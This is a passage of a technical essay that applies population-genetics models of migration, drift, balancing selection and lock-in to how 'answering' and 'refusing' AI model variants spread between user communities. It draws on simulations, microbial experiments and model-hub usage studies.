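At the highest level of migration, every community could draw all its copies from a common pool each generation. All communities would start with the same mixture, users in each would choose according to their own preferences, and the results would go back into the pool. Howard Levene published a model of this process in 1953, which *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances* (2010) credits as the first theoretical model of how differences in fitness between places affect a population.

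Local preferences can keep two variants in use even under such mixing. In an example with two equal communities, an answering copy leads to 1.5 times as many new adoptions as a refusing one in the first community, and 0.6 times as many in the second. Each community always supplies half of the pool, however well its models do.

When answering copies are rare, they multiply by about 1.5 in one community and 0.6 in the other, an average of 1.05, so they increase. When refusing copies are rare, they multiply by about 0.67 (1/1.5) in the first community and 1.67 (1/0.6) in the second, an average of 1.17, so they increase too. The two variants balance when answering copies make up 25% of the pool. The first community then raises that share to 33.3% and the second lowers it to 16.7%, which average to 25%.

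When two communities prefer different variants, both variants can increase when rare because each community has a fixed number of places. Once a variant fills most of the places in the community that prefers it, it can gain few more there, while its rival can still gain many in the other community. *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (2011) describes this as an advantage for the rarer type that comes from separate local competition, so users need not care whether a variant is rare.

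If the same two preferences instead alternated from one generation to the next in a single community, the answering variant would eventually disappear, because the ratio of answering to refusing copies would be multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two generations.

Biologists call it soft selection when each community's share of the pool is fixed. *A general condition for adaptive genetic polymorphism* (2014) credits Dempster with pointing out in 1955 that Levene's result depends on these fixed shares. Under hard selection, a community's share grows with the success of its copies. Local limits then no longer protect the rarer variant, and Bürger shows that the population behaves like a single well-mixed one where each variant's success is its average over all communities.

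For hard selection we need actual numbers of adoptions as well as ratios. If a refusing copy leads to one adoption in either community, an answering copy leads to 1.5 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The averages are 1.05 for answering and 1 for refusing, so the answering variant takes over.

But the same ratios can give the opposite result. Suppose that in the second community an answering copy leads to one adoption and a refusing copy leads to 1.67. The averages become 1.25 for answering and 1.33 for refusing, and the refusing variant takes over. Under soft selection, the answering variant settles at 25% in both versions of the example.

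A company with a fixed number of assistants in each department is close to soft selection. Public communities that attract users when their models work well are closer to hard selection. Many real cases probably lie in between.

Under complete mixing, soft selection also makes little difference unless preferences are strong. With a ratio of 1.5 in the first community, both variants persist if the ratio in the second is between 0.50 and 0.75. With a ratio of 1.05 in the first, both persist only if the ratio in the second is between 0.950 and about 0.955. Preferences of a few per cent would therefore have to cancel almost exactly for both variants to persist. Otherwise, the variant with the better average takes over.

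### Small communities

The thresholds above assume that communities are large enough to ignore drift. In a small community, a variant can die out even when m is well below its limit. In the earlier example, the community prefers answering copies with s = 0.05 and takes 2% of its copies from a refusing source, which gives a predicted answering share of 60%. With 10,000 copies, the share typically stays within about 2 percentage points of that level. With 100 copies, it typically strays by 20 points and eventually reaches zero.

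With drift included, the equation gives an average time to loss of roughly 800 generations for a community of 100, or about 16 years with weekly replacement, and hundreds of billions of generations for a community of 1,000. But the advantage of size shrinks quickly near the threshold. At m = 0.04, where the predicted share is 20%, even a community of 1,000 loses the variant after about 1,500 generations on average.

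When communities have opposite preferences, drift erodes the coexistence of variants in the same way. Kang and Park (2017), in *Demographic-noise-induced fixation in subdivided populations with migration*, derived the probability and average time of fixation for two types on linked islands, and their simulations agreed with the formulas. Constable and McKane found that when selection is weak, both quantities are nearly the same whether or not the equations without drift have a stable mixture. Small groups with slight preferences would therefore lose variants at about the rate expected from drift alone, even where the condition for coexistence holds.

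## What if rare variants have an advantage?

When users favour whichever variant is rarer in their own community, more copying between communities can keep both variants in use. Small communities lose variants by chance, and once only one is left, the preference for the rarer variant has no effect. Copying from other communities brings the missing variant back. If this happens too rarely, one variant takes over the whole population, even though users everywhere favour the rarer one.

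### A preference for rarity

Biologists call this balancing selection. In its simplest form, a variant's advantage falls in a straight line as its share of the community rises:

S(x) = s(x* − x) · x(1 − x).

With s = 0.01 and x* = 0.2, an answering variant has an advantage of 0.15% when it makes up 5% of a community, no advantage at 20%, and a disadvantage of 0.3% at 50%. In a very large community, its share settles at 20%.

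In nature, balancing selection helps explain why the gene variant behind sickle-cell anaemia persists. A team using AI models might want a second one that fails on different inputs from its first, so a variant that few people nearby are running would be more useful to it than another copy of the common one. The next section covers whether users actually choose this way. This advantage also differs from the one in Levene's model, where the rarer variant gained from the fixed number of places in each community and users ignored rarity.

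### One small community

In a small community, a preference for rare variants gives them little protection against drift. In an isolated community of 100 copies, half of them answering, one variant replaces the other after 139 generations on average if users have no preference. If users prefer the rarer variant, with x* = 0.5, the average rises to about 150 generations at s = 0.01 and only about 360 at s = 0.1.

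The product sK determines how much the preference helps. With s = 0.01, a community of 1,000 copies keeps both variants for about 3,600 generations, and a community of 10,000 keeps them for trillions of generations. Large communities can therefore keep both variants without migration, which matters most for small communities.

### From one community to all of them

Lombardo and colleagues found a way to extend the analysis of single communities to the whole population, and developed it further in *Fixation properties of subdivided populations with balancing selection* (Lombardo, Gambassi and Dall'Asta, 2014). The method relies on migration pulling each community towards the overall average much faster than the average itself moves. The pull takes about 1/m generations, or 100 if m = 0.01. The average moves slowly because selection is weak and the random changes in many communities largely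 cancel out. With 50 communities of 100 copies, M = 1 and s = 0.01, selection takes at least 300 generations to change the average appreciably, and drift takes thousands.

So while the average x̄ stays almost constant, the individual communities have time to spread out around it. If selection is weak, they follow the distribution given earlier for the neutral case. Averaging the selection term over all the communities then gives an equation for x̄ alone.

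The average has a surprising feature. The factor xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is zero in a community that has fixed one variant and largest in a community with an even mixture. Whether a variant gains or loses overall therefore depends on its average frequency when each community counts in proportion to xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). For the neutral distribution, this weighted frequency is

x̃ = (M·x̄ + 1/2) / (M + 1).

With heavy migration, x̃ is almost equal to x̄. With very little migration, x̃ is close to 1/2 whatever x̄ is, because the few communities that still contain both variants are about equally likely to have any mixture of them.

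Suppose M = 1 and the answering variant makes up 1% of all copies. Most communities have no answering copies, but drift has made the variant fairly common in some of the others, so x̃ is 25.5%. If x* is 20%, users in the communities where their preference has any effect find the variant slightly too common and move away from it. It keeps declining even though its overall share is far below 20%.

Putting x̃ into the selection term gives an equation of the same form as for a single community:

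dx̄/dt = sₑ(xₑ − x̄) · x̄(1 − x̄) + noise of variance x̄(1 − x̄)/Ne.

Ne is the effective population size from the neutral case, CK(1 + 1/(2M)). The effective strength of selection is

sₑ = s / [(1 + 1/M)(1 + 1/(2M))],

and the effective target is

xₑ = x* + (x* − 1/2)/M.

Limited migration weakens selection by two factors. The first, 1 + 1/(2M), arises because part of the diversity lies between communities, where users cannot act on it. The second, 1 + 1/M, arises because x̃ responds only partly to changes in x̄. Together they reduce selection to a third of its original strength at M = 1 and to 1/66 at M = 0.1.

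Limited migration also moves the share at which the population settles further from 1/2. If users want 40% of copies to answer, the population settles at 39% when M = 10, 30% when M = 1 and 20% when M = 0.5.

### The coexistence transition

At some level of migration the target reaches zero. Below that level, selection pushes the rarer variant out altogether. A variant can increase when very rare only if x* is greater than x̃, which is 1/(2(M + 1)) when x̄ is close to zero. The same argument applies to the other variant, so with very many communities and weak selection both variants persist only if

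1/(2(M + 1)) < x* < 1 − 1/(2(M + 1)).

At M = 1 the lower limit is 1/4, so a variant with x* = 0.4 persists and one with x* = 0.2 disappears. For the second to persist, 1/(2(M + 1)) must be below 0.2, which means M must be above 1.5. A variant with x* = 0.1 needs more than 4 migrants per generation, and one with x* = 0.05 needs more than 9. If x* is 0.5, any migration is enough.

For x* = 0.2, the formulas give these long-run values.

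| M | Overall share of the rarer variant | Within-community diversity | Total diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 19% | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Migration increases both kinds of diversity when rare variants have an advantage, whereas it reduced total diversity and could eliminate one variant when communities preferred different variants. In communities of 100 copies, raising M from 1 to 5 raises m from 1% to 5%. In the earlier example of a community that prefers answering copies with s = 0.05 but draws on a refusing source, this increase takes the answering variant from a predicted 80% to extinction. With a preference for rarity and x* = 0.2, the same increase takes the answering variant from extinction to 14%.

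Lombardo and colleagues explain the transition by splitting selection into two parts. One pulls the overall frequency towards 1/2, which protects both variants. The other acts like a constant preference for one variant, with strength sₑ(xₑ − 1/2). Less migration weakens the pull towards 1/2 more than it weakens the preference, and the rarer variant is lost once the preference's strength exceeds sₑ/2. They credit A. Robertson with noticing in 1962 that even in an undivided population, balancing selection delays fixation only if x* is far enough from 0 and 1.

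### What the simulations found

On both sides of the transition, drift eventually fixes one variant if the number of communities is finite, but the time to fixation grows differently as communities are added. Lombardo and colleagues simulated communities of 100 copies, starting from equal shares, with M = 1 and sK = 1 (s = 0.01).

For x* = 0.4, which is inside the range where both variants should persist, the mean fixation time divided by the total number of copies grew roughly as

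exp(0.46 + 0.025C).

For x* = 0.2, outside the range, the total time was roughly

100 × (16 ln C − 27) generations,

so it grew only with the natural logarithm of C. The table compares these fitted formulas with the neutral result from earlier.

| Communities | x* = 0.4 | No preference | x* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27,600 generations | 10,400 generations | 3,600 generations |
| 100 | 193,000 generations | 20,800 generations | 4,700 generations |

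Doubling the number of communities makes fixation take seven times as long for x* = 0.4 but only about a third longer for x* = 0.2. A preference for rarity can also eliminate a variant sooner than no preference would, as the last column shows. The answering variant starts with an equal share, well above its 20% target, so selection reduces it from the beginning, and limited migration keeps selection from supporting it later.

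### Slow extinction

A variant on the losing side of the transition can still survive for a long time. When it is rare and there are very many communities, its share shrinks exponentially with a time constant of 1/(sₑ|xₑ|). With s = 0.01, M = 1 and x* = 0.2, sₑ is 0.0033 and xₑ is −0.1, so the time constant is 3,000 generations. With weekly replacement, the share would take 58 years to fall to 37% of its starting value, and a share of 1% would fall to about 0.92% in five years.

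Nobody could detect such a change in a few years of records, so a rare variant that stays steady for that long may be on either side of the transition. In the simulations with 50 communities, fixation came after about 3,600 generations because drift removed the last copies. With many more communities, the slow decline would last longer.

### The worst level of migration

The transition concerns which variants survive when there are very many communities. With a moderate number, it is more useful to ask how long both variants last. Lombardo and colleagues found that the mean time to fixation can be shortest at an intermediate level of migration, which does not happen in the neutral case.

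For x* = 0.5 and an even start, they derived

T = Ne ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ exp[sₑNe · y(1 − z²)/4] / (1 − yz²) dy dz.

With no selection, the double integral equals 2·ln 2 and T is the familiar 1.39 Ne. With selection, it grows almost exponentially once sₑNe is large. Multiplying the two effective quantities gives

sₑNe = sKC · M/(M + 1).

Migration therefore has two opposing effects on T. It lowers Ne, which speeds up drift, and it raises sₑNe, which makes it harder for drift to push the population away from an even mixture. The formula gives the following times for 30 communities of 100 copies with s = 0.01.

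| M | No preference | Rare variants favoured, x* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 212,000 generations | 217,000 generations |
| 0.1 | 25,000 generations | 31,000 generations |
| 0.3 | 11,100 generations | 20,500 generations |
| 1 | 6,200 generations | 31,400 generations |
| 10 | 4,400 generations | 173,000 generations |

When M is very small, the preference for rarity makes almost no difference, and the time falls as migration increases, much as it does without selection. The time is shortest near M = 0.3. Beyond that, the communities increasingly behave like one large population in which selection can hold both variants near 50%. Only a rare run of chance events across many communities can then end the coexistence, and more migration makes such a coordinated change harder. Simulations with the same settings agreed well with the formula, and a correction for stronger selection improved the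 fit.

The minimum exists only if sKC is above about 5.2. With 5,000 copies, this requires s to be above about 0.001, a value that gives a very rare variant an advantage of only 0.05% when x* = 0.5. Below the threshold, selection is too weak to change the neutral pattern, in which every increase in migration shortens coexistence. As sKC rises far above the threshold, the minimum moves to lower levels of migration. When x* differs from 0.5, the minimum appears over a range of x* that widens as sKC increases and includes all values once sKC exceeds about 10.

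Total diversity after a given number of generations, averaged over many simulations, was also lowest at roughly the level of migration where fixation was fastest. Mikkel Schierup and others had already found a dip in diversity at intermediate migration in models where mutation keeps supplying new variants, so the effect doesn't require variants to be lost permanently.

As in the neutral case, complete isolation is an exception, because the population as a whole almost certainly keeps both variants.

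### Communities as voters

For very low migration, Lombardo and colleagues replace the island model with a simpler one. If migrants are rare enough, a community has time to fix one variant before the next migrant arrives. It spends nearly all its time in one of two states, all answering or all refusing, so it can be treated as a voter with one of two opinions. Occasionally two voters with different opinions exchange a copy, and one of them may change its mind. (Physicists call this a voter model and use it for many processes that have nothing to do with elections.)

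If p is the chance that a single arriving copy takes over a community, then for x* = 0.5 and an even start the mean fixation time is

T = C · ln 2 / (M · p(1 − p)).

Without a preference, p is 1/K, or 1% in a community of 100. Under a preference for rarity, a newly arrived copy has an advantage because it is the only one of its kind, which raises p to about 1.2% with s = 0.01 and 2.1% with s = 0.05. With 30 communities and M = 0.005, the formula gives about 420,000 generations to fixation without a preference and 204,000 with s = 0.05. At very low migration, a moderate preference for rarity therefore roughly halves the time that both variants last, because communities switch from one variant to the other more often.

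The two-opinion model cannot explain why heavier migration prolongs coexistence, since it leaves out communities that contain both variants. Lombardo and colleagues therefore added a third, undecided state, which a community enters when an imported copy gains a foothold and leaves when one variant wins. The average time for a voter to change its opinion is then roughly

1/(M·P) + Tᵤ,

where P is the chance that an imported copy brings the community into the undecided state and Tᵤ is how long that state lasts. A stronger preference for rarity raises P, which shortens the first term, but it also lengthens Tᵤ. As s increases from zero, the fixation time therefore falls at first and later rises. Simulations of the full island model with M = 0.005 showed the same fall and rise. The undecided state also reproduces the minimum at intermediate migration, at least qualitatively, which supports the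 explanation that coexistence depends on having communities with both variants.

### Rare locally or rare everywhere

All these results assume that users respond to how common a variant is in their own community. This assumption fits a team that wants a different second model, but other advantages of rarity depend on the whole population. For example, attackers might write exploits for whichever variant has the most copies worldwide, which would make rarer variants safer to run in every community.

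In that case the advantage is s(x* − x̄), the same in every community. Averaging over communities then leaves the target at x* for any level of migration above zero, so the transition disappears. Limited migration still weakens selection by a factor of 1 + 1/(2M), but it raises Ne by the same factor, so the product sₑNe is sKC and migration affects the fixation time only through Ne. More migration therefore always shortens coexistence, as in the neutral case. Going from M = 0.1 to M = 10 cuts the time by a factor of nearly six, whereas in the table above the same change makes it more than five times as long.

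The effect of copying between communities therefore depends on where a variant must be rare to have an advantage.

### Where the formulas stop working

The simple formula for the transition requires sₑ to be much smaller than m. The ratio sₑ/m is highest near M = 0.7, where it is about a third of sK, so the formula is safe to use at every level of migration only if sK is small. It still worked well in the simulations with sK = 1.

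Stronger selection makes coexistence easier. Lombardo and colleagues give a more general condition, which can be solved numerically. At M = 1, the lowest x* at which both variants persist falls from 0.25 under weak selection to about 0.20 when sK = 10 and 0.11 when sK = 100 (communities of 1,000 and 10,000 copies if s = 0.01). The minimum numbers of migrants in the examples above (1.5, 4 and 9 per generation) are therefore a guide for small communities, or for very slight preferences in larger ones.

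The model also assumes two variants, communities of equal and constant size, and equal migration between every pair of communities. Cases with many variants, including those where each beats one rival and loses to another, need a different analysis. The model does not allow anyone to recreate a lost variant. If people regularly recreate one by fine-tuning, it can stay in use at a low level even where the formula predicts extinction, although selection will keep removing it.

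*Slow spatial migration can help eradicate cooperative antimicrobial resistance in time-varying environments* (Hernández-Navarro, Distefano and colleagues, 2025) simulates two strains of bacteria in a grid of 400 communities. Resistant cells break down a drug, which protects their sensitive neighbours but puts the resistant cells at some disadvantage. When a community has fewer than 40 resistant cells, the drug holds back the sensitive strain and the resistant strain gains. Above 40, the sensitive strain is protected without having to break down the drug itself, so it does better. The resistant strain therefore has an advantage when rare. Under constant conditions, migration helps the two strains coexist, but changes in community size can reverse this effect.

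The researchers then made all the communities shrink and regrow together at random intervals. A severe crash may leave a community with no resistant cells. When communities were 400 times larger at their peak than at their smallest, the resistant strain died out fastest at m of about 0.0003. At that rate, it disappeared from the whole grid within 240 to 270 generations in at least 90% of runs. With no migration, it took more than 500 generations to die out in that share of runs.

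Without migration, resistant cells sometimes took over a community by chance and then stayed there, because no sensitive cells were left to compete with them. A few sensitive migrants were enough to restore the mixture, and a later crash could then remove the resistant cells. Much faster migration had the opposite effect, because it brought resistant cells back to communities that had lost them. Communities of AI users could behave similarly if they all cut back and expanded at the same time, but the result also depends on the crashes being severe and frequent.

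### Experiments with microbes

The coexistence transition resembles one physicists had already studied in growing colonies of microbes, where neighbouring cells take the place of linked communities. In *Asymmetric Mutualism in Two- and Three-Dimensional Range Expansions*, Lavrentovich and Nelson (2013) modelled two types that help each other as they spread into new territory. Drift at the edge of the colony tends to separate the types, but in their model this separation was much weaker in three dimensions than in two.

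*Genetic drift opposes mutualism during spatial population expansion* (Müller, Neugeboren and colleagues, 2014) tested the conflict between drift and mutual benefit in yeast. The researchers engineered one strain to leak the amino acid leucine and another to leak tryptophan, and neither strain could make the amino acid the other leaked. The rarer strain has an advantage because it has many suppliers and few competitors for what they leak. The researchers put drops of the mixed strains on agar, a nutrient jelly, and watched the colonies spread for a week.

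On agar with neither amino acid, the strains had to stay together to grow. Colonies that started with different proportions ended up with about equal amounts of the two strains at their edges, in patches about 0.05 mm wide. When the agar supplied plenty of both amino acids, the strains separated into large sectors, and the final proportions depended on the initial ones.

At intermediate doses, each strain depended less on its partner as the amino acid supply increased, which weakened selection for coexistence. The strains began to separate at about a quarter of the concentration at which amino acids stop limiting growth. Both would still have benefited from staying mixed at that point, because the agar alone supported only a quarter of a well-fed strain's maximum growth rate. Drift separated them anyway, and the colonies grew more slowly than a well-mixed population would have.

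According to the theory Müller and colleagues used, selection for coexistence must be stronger than D_g²/D_s, where D_g measures drift at the colony's edge and D_s measures how quickly cells mix along it. With independently measured values, this threshold predicted the observed dose. More mixing lowers the strength of selection needed, as in the island model. An unequal supply of the two amino acids also made it easier for one strain to take over, much as an x* far from 1/2 does in the island model.

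Momeni, Brileya and colleagues (2013), in *Strong inter-population cooperation leads to partner intermixing in microbial communities*, found the mixing effect in a methane-producing community and in a different pair of yeast strains, which exchanged adenine and lysine. The yeast partners grew over each other in patches 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre high, and communities that started with different ratios of the two strains converged towards a similar ratio. Strains that only competed formed separate columns. In the team's simulations, the partners mixed less if nutrients spread instantly through the whole community, because a cell then gained little from being near its partner.

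This last result suggests that moving the benefits has quite different effects from moving the organisms. *Public good diffusion limits microbial mutualism* (2014) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. In its model, higher migration stabilises coexistence, but cooperation breaks down once the shared nutrients diffuse faster than a critical rate. An AI counterpart would be a community that can use a rare model's output through a shared service and so has no reason to run its own copy.

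These experiments confirm that drift can overcome selection for coexistence when that selection is too weak. They do not test the formula 1/(2(M + 1)), because the cells lived in continuous colonies and the researchers varied the strength of cooperation, not the number of migrants. *Dispersal promotes stability and persistence of exploited yeast mutualisms* comes closer to a test, because its yeast lived in separate communities that exchanged members. Dispersal helped two cooperating strains persist alongside a third that consumed lysine and gave nothing in return, but the formula applies to two variants, not three.

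## Do users favour popular variants, and what follows if they do?

Users probably favour popular models when they choose from a public hub, but the evidence is indirect. If users favour whichever variant is most common in their own community, the community locks in to that variant. Two communities can keep different variants only while they copy little from each other. Above a certain rate of copying, one variant takes over both.

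### How people choose a model

When users copy each other at random, as in the neutral case, a variant with 60% of a community's copies gets about 60% of new adoptions. The common variant has an advantage only if it gets more than that share, and the rare variant has the advantage if the common one gets less.

A list sorted by downloads can favour the common variant. Suppose half of all new users install the variant at the top of the list, and the rest pick an existing copy at random. A variant with 60% of the copies then gets 50% + 30% = 80% of new adoptions.

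Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning From the Best* that Hugging Face users can sort models by downloads or likes, and that models near the top are easier to find. Across the 66,909 models in the study, the rank correlation between downloads and likes was only 0.36, so the two orders differ a good deal. Users can also sort by trending status (*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, 2025), and the site gives every model a trending score for this purpose, according to Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

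| How users choose | Variant favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Download and like counts | The common one | Users see the most popular models first |
| Trending lists | Whichever is gaining attention | A rare newcomer can rank above an established model |
| Leaderboards | Neither | Scores measure performance, so the winner has the same advantage whether it is rare or common |
| Recommendations | Neither, or the common one | Following one person's advice is random copying, but following the majority of several favours the common variant |
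| Defaults in local tools | Whichever the toolmaker picks | Many users never change the setting |
| Fit to a task or language | Neither | Communities with different needs prefer different variants |

Defaults can move users away from a common variant or towards it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that AI developers usually switch the default model in their own consumer products as soon as they release a new one, while businesses that have tested a model for their own systems switch more slowly. A toolmaker who makes the most downloaded model the default would add to its lead.

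### The Music Lab experiment

The best experimental evidence on popularity comes from music. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

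In a first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In a second, people who saw the counts saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among independent listeners, who chose without counts, and the sorted column increased the inequality. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between groups of independent listeners. Songs popular with the independent listeners rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and unpopular ones rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

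The eight worlds were in effect isolated communities with the same starting point, and they came to favour different songs. But the experiment does not show that the leading songs won a larger share of new downloads than they had of earlier ones. Copying earlier downloads in strict proportion would also produce more unequal and less predictable results than choosing independently. The songs also did not compete for a fixed number of places, since a participant could download several.

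### Popularity on model hubs

Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) report in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* that 0.0015% of models on Hugging Face account for 95% of downloads. They also tested more than 2,000 fine-tuned models from four families, using 2,500 questions. Every family contained little-used models that beat the popular ones, so users do not reliably find the best models. One derivative of Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.0% on mathematics problems, against 83.2% for the popular version, and cost no more to run.

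Some of the smaller gains, such as the overall gain of 0.8 percentage points in one family, may be luck, because the best of several hundred scores on a limited test is likely to be inflated by chance. But luck cannot explain a gain of nearly 13 points. Kahana and colleagues also found that over 90% of these overlooked models had no documentation of the skill they were good at. Users may therefore have chosen the official versions because they lacked information, not because those versions were popular.

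Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, studied the 500 most downloaded models for judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Correlations between download rank and performance ranged from 0.09 to 0.27 when they tested the models as they were, and from −0.15 to 0.21 after further training. They suggest that users may favour models because they are visible. Their example is a model that ranked 12th by downloads but 266th on a set of easy tweets. The model's name shows that it is for German, but the tweets are in English, so its downloads may reflect demand from German speakers.

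Wu and colleagues compared the most popular 10% of their models with the least popular 80%. The popular ones had longer documentation, more code examples and more links to papers and code. Good documentation may attract users, or popular models may attract people who improve it. The study left out models with fewer than two likes, which removed about 900,000 of the 967,000 that had passed its earlier filters. Its results therefore apply to models that had already attracted some attention.

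Popularity doesn't seem to keep a model growing indefinitely. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) predicted downloads using a model of how scientific papers gather citations. The fit was poor overall because different AI models followed different paths. For recent DeepSeek models, cumulative downloads rose steeply after launch and then levelled off.

### Do rare variants have an advantage?

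An advantage to rarity is easier to find in baby names. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) used records of 245 million people in the United States to estimate how a name's growth depends on how common it is. Names given to about 1 in 10,000 babies grew by 1.4% a year, while names given to more than 1 in 100 shrank by 1.6%. France, Norway and the Netherlands had similar patterns.

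A preference for new dog breeds, which start out rare, may explain why breeds seemed to follow the same rule. In 80 years of American registrations, the rarest breeds grew by 16% a year on average and the most common slowly declined. But breeds also went through booms and busts, so a breed with the same share of registrations could grow at one time and shrink at another. Newberry and Plotkin reproduced both patterns in a simulation where owners simply preferred newer breeds.

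AI models pose the same problem because every new release starts with no users. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three releases on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Usage of each new model jumped, then stabilised within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly replaced earlier Claude Sonnet models, while Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without obviously taking usage from its rivals. These models are not open-weight, but an analysis of open-weight models that ignored release dates could also credit rarity for growth that came from demand for the newest model.

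On OpenRouter, leading open-weight models have not stayed dominant. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that two DeepSeek models handled over half of open-weight traffic in late 2024. A year later, no single model had more than about 25%. Closed models' share of OpenRouter traffic also fell. It was roughly 80% in mid-2025, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and by July 2026 closed models from the four leading US laboratories had 23%. These two figures are not directly comparable, but the shift is large. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its users are probably less likely than most to stay with a popular model out of habit.

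Some users also want unusual behaviour. Roleplay made up about 52% of open-weight traffic in Aubakirova and colleagues' data, and they suggest that lighter content filtering attracts roleplay users. But a model with few filters would suit roleplay just as well if everyone ran it, so these users seem to share a preference for that behaviour rather than for rarity. A rare variant can still benefit from an unfilled niche until it fills that niche.

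Some users keep the version they already have. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that older open-weight versions stayed in use on commercial services after newer ones came out, even though the top five of 16 model families received 87% of requests. People who have already tested an application with one version have a reason to keep it. Keeping an older version favours neither common nor rare variants, but it makes a generation longer.

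### How one community locks in

A simple way to model a preference for popularity is to let a variant's advantage rise in a straight line with its share:

S(x) = b·x(1 − x)(x − 1/2).

This is the earlier formula for a preference for rarity, with x* = 1/2 and the sign reversed. With b = 0.24, a variant has an advantage of 2.4% when it makes up 60% of the community and 9.6% at 90%. It has a disadvantage of 2.4% at 40% and 9.6% at 10%.

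This formula follows exactly if each new user asks three others which variant they run and adopts the majority's choice. The chance of adopting a variant with share x is then x³ + 3x²(1 − x), which exceeds x by 2x(1 − x)(x − 1/2), so b = 2. If 12% of new users do this and the rest copy one person at random, b is 0.24.

In a large community, whichever variant starts ahead takes over. With b = 0.24, a variant that starts at 55% reaches 99% in about 65 generations. In a community of 100 copies, the same variant takes over only about 64% of the time, because drift can push it below half before its advantage builds up, but with 10,000 copies it almost always takes over.

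Lock-in can also keep out a better variant. If users have a constant preference s for one variant as well as a preference b for popularity, that variant takes over from any share above 1/2 − s/b. For s = 0.05 this threshold is 29%, so a variant starting at 1% would die out. It can spread from a very low share only if s is above b/2, or 0.12. This could be one reason good fine-tunes remain unused, though missing documentation is another.

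### Two communities locked in to opposite variants

Now suppose two large communities are locked in to opposite variants, and each takes a share m of its copies from the other every generation. The answering variant's share in the first community follows

dx₁/dt = b·x₁(1 − x₁)(x₁ − 1/2) + m(x₂ − x₁).

The equation for the second community is the same with the subscripts exchanged. If the communities are mirror images, so that x₂ = 1 − x₁, this becomes

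dx₁/dt = (x₁ − 1/2)·[b·x₁(1 − x₁) − 2m].

Selection and migration balance when the bracket is zero, which means x₁(1 − x₁) = 2m/b. Since x₁(1 − x₁) is never more than 1/4, this is possible only if m is at most b/8.

For the communities to stay different, the balance must also survive small disturbances. Suppose chance raises the answering variant by the same small amount in both communities. The difference between them has not changed, so migration does nothing to correct the disturbance. Whether it grows or shrinks depends on the slope of the selection term,

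S′(x) = b·[3x(1 − x) − 1/2],

which is the same in both communities. The disturbance shrinks only if the slope is negative, so x(1 − x) must be below 1/6. Putting in the balance value 2m/b gives

m < b/12.

Disturbances that move the communities in opposite directions fade faster, because migration helps to correct them. With b = 0.24, the two communities can therefore stay locked in to opposite variants only if m is below 0.02. (In the island model's general equation, the average x̄ includes the receiving community. If m has that meaning, the limit is b/6.)

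| m | Majority variant's share in each community | Within-community diversity | Total diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 96% | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 91% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Just below 0.02 | 79% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.02 | 100%, the same variant in both | 0 | 0 |

Up to the threshold, more copying gives users more variety in their own community without reducing total diversity. Just beyond it, both collapse. When communities have fixed opposite preferences, total diversity instead falls gradually as copying increases.

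As m rises, the split becomes fragile before it disappears. At m = 0.01, answering copies make up 9% of the refusing community, which would switch if their share rose to about 41%. At m = 0.018, they make up 18%, and a rise to about 31% would be enough. A developer could cause such a switch by giving away many copies of one variant.

When m is above b/12, the variant with more copies across both communities takes over. Suppose m is 0.025, all copies in the first community answer, and 98% of those in the second refuse. Copies that answer then make up 51% of the total. Their share falls towards 50% at first, while the communities become more alike, but then rises, reaching 99% after about 225 generations, or just over four years with weekly replacement.

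The same pattern occurs in genetics as underdominance, where individuals with two different versions of a gene do worse than those with two identical ones. Most carriers of a rare version also carry the common one, so rarity is a disadvantage. Bürger describes a 1972 result by Karlin and James McGregor for two such populations. Without migration, the two populations together have nine equilibria. In the four stable ones, each population has only one version of the gene, which may or may not be the same in both. All nine equilibria remain when migration is weak, and several disappear in stages as it increases. With the formula for S(x) used here, the number falls from nine to five at m = b/12 and from five to three at m = b/8.

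### More communities and smaller ones

The threshold depends on how many other communities share the local majority. If many communities divide evenly between the two variants, about half of each community's imports come from places like itself, and the limit rises to b/6, or 0.04 in the example. A single community that differs from all the others has no such support. Its variant's share follows

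dx/dt = x·[b(1 − x)(x − 1/2) − m].

The first term in the bracket is at most b/16, which it reaches at x = 3/4, so the limit falls to b/16, or 0.015.

These limits ignore drift. In a locked-in community of 100 copies with b = 0.24, a single imported copy of the other variant has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of taking over, so with one import every ten generations the community would stay locked in for about 130,000 generations on average. With b = 0.01, the chance is 1 in 118, close to the 1 in 100 that applies without any preference, and the community would stay locked in for only about 1,200 generations on average.

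Altrock, Traulsen and Reed (2011), in *Stability Properties of Underdominance in Finite Subdivided Populations*, studied whether a disease-resistance gene could take over one insect population without spreading to the next. They simulated two populations connected by migration, with as few as 40 gene copies each. Selection was strong, and thresholds calculated without genetic drift still predicted the outcome well in populations this small. Below the critical migration rate, the two populations could keep different versions of the gene for a long time, but above it one version soon took over both.

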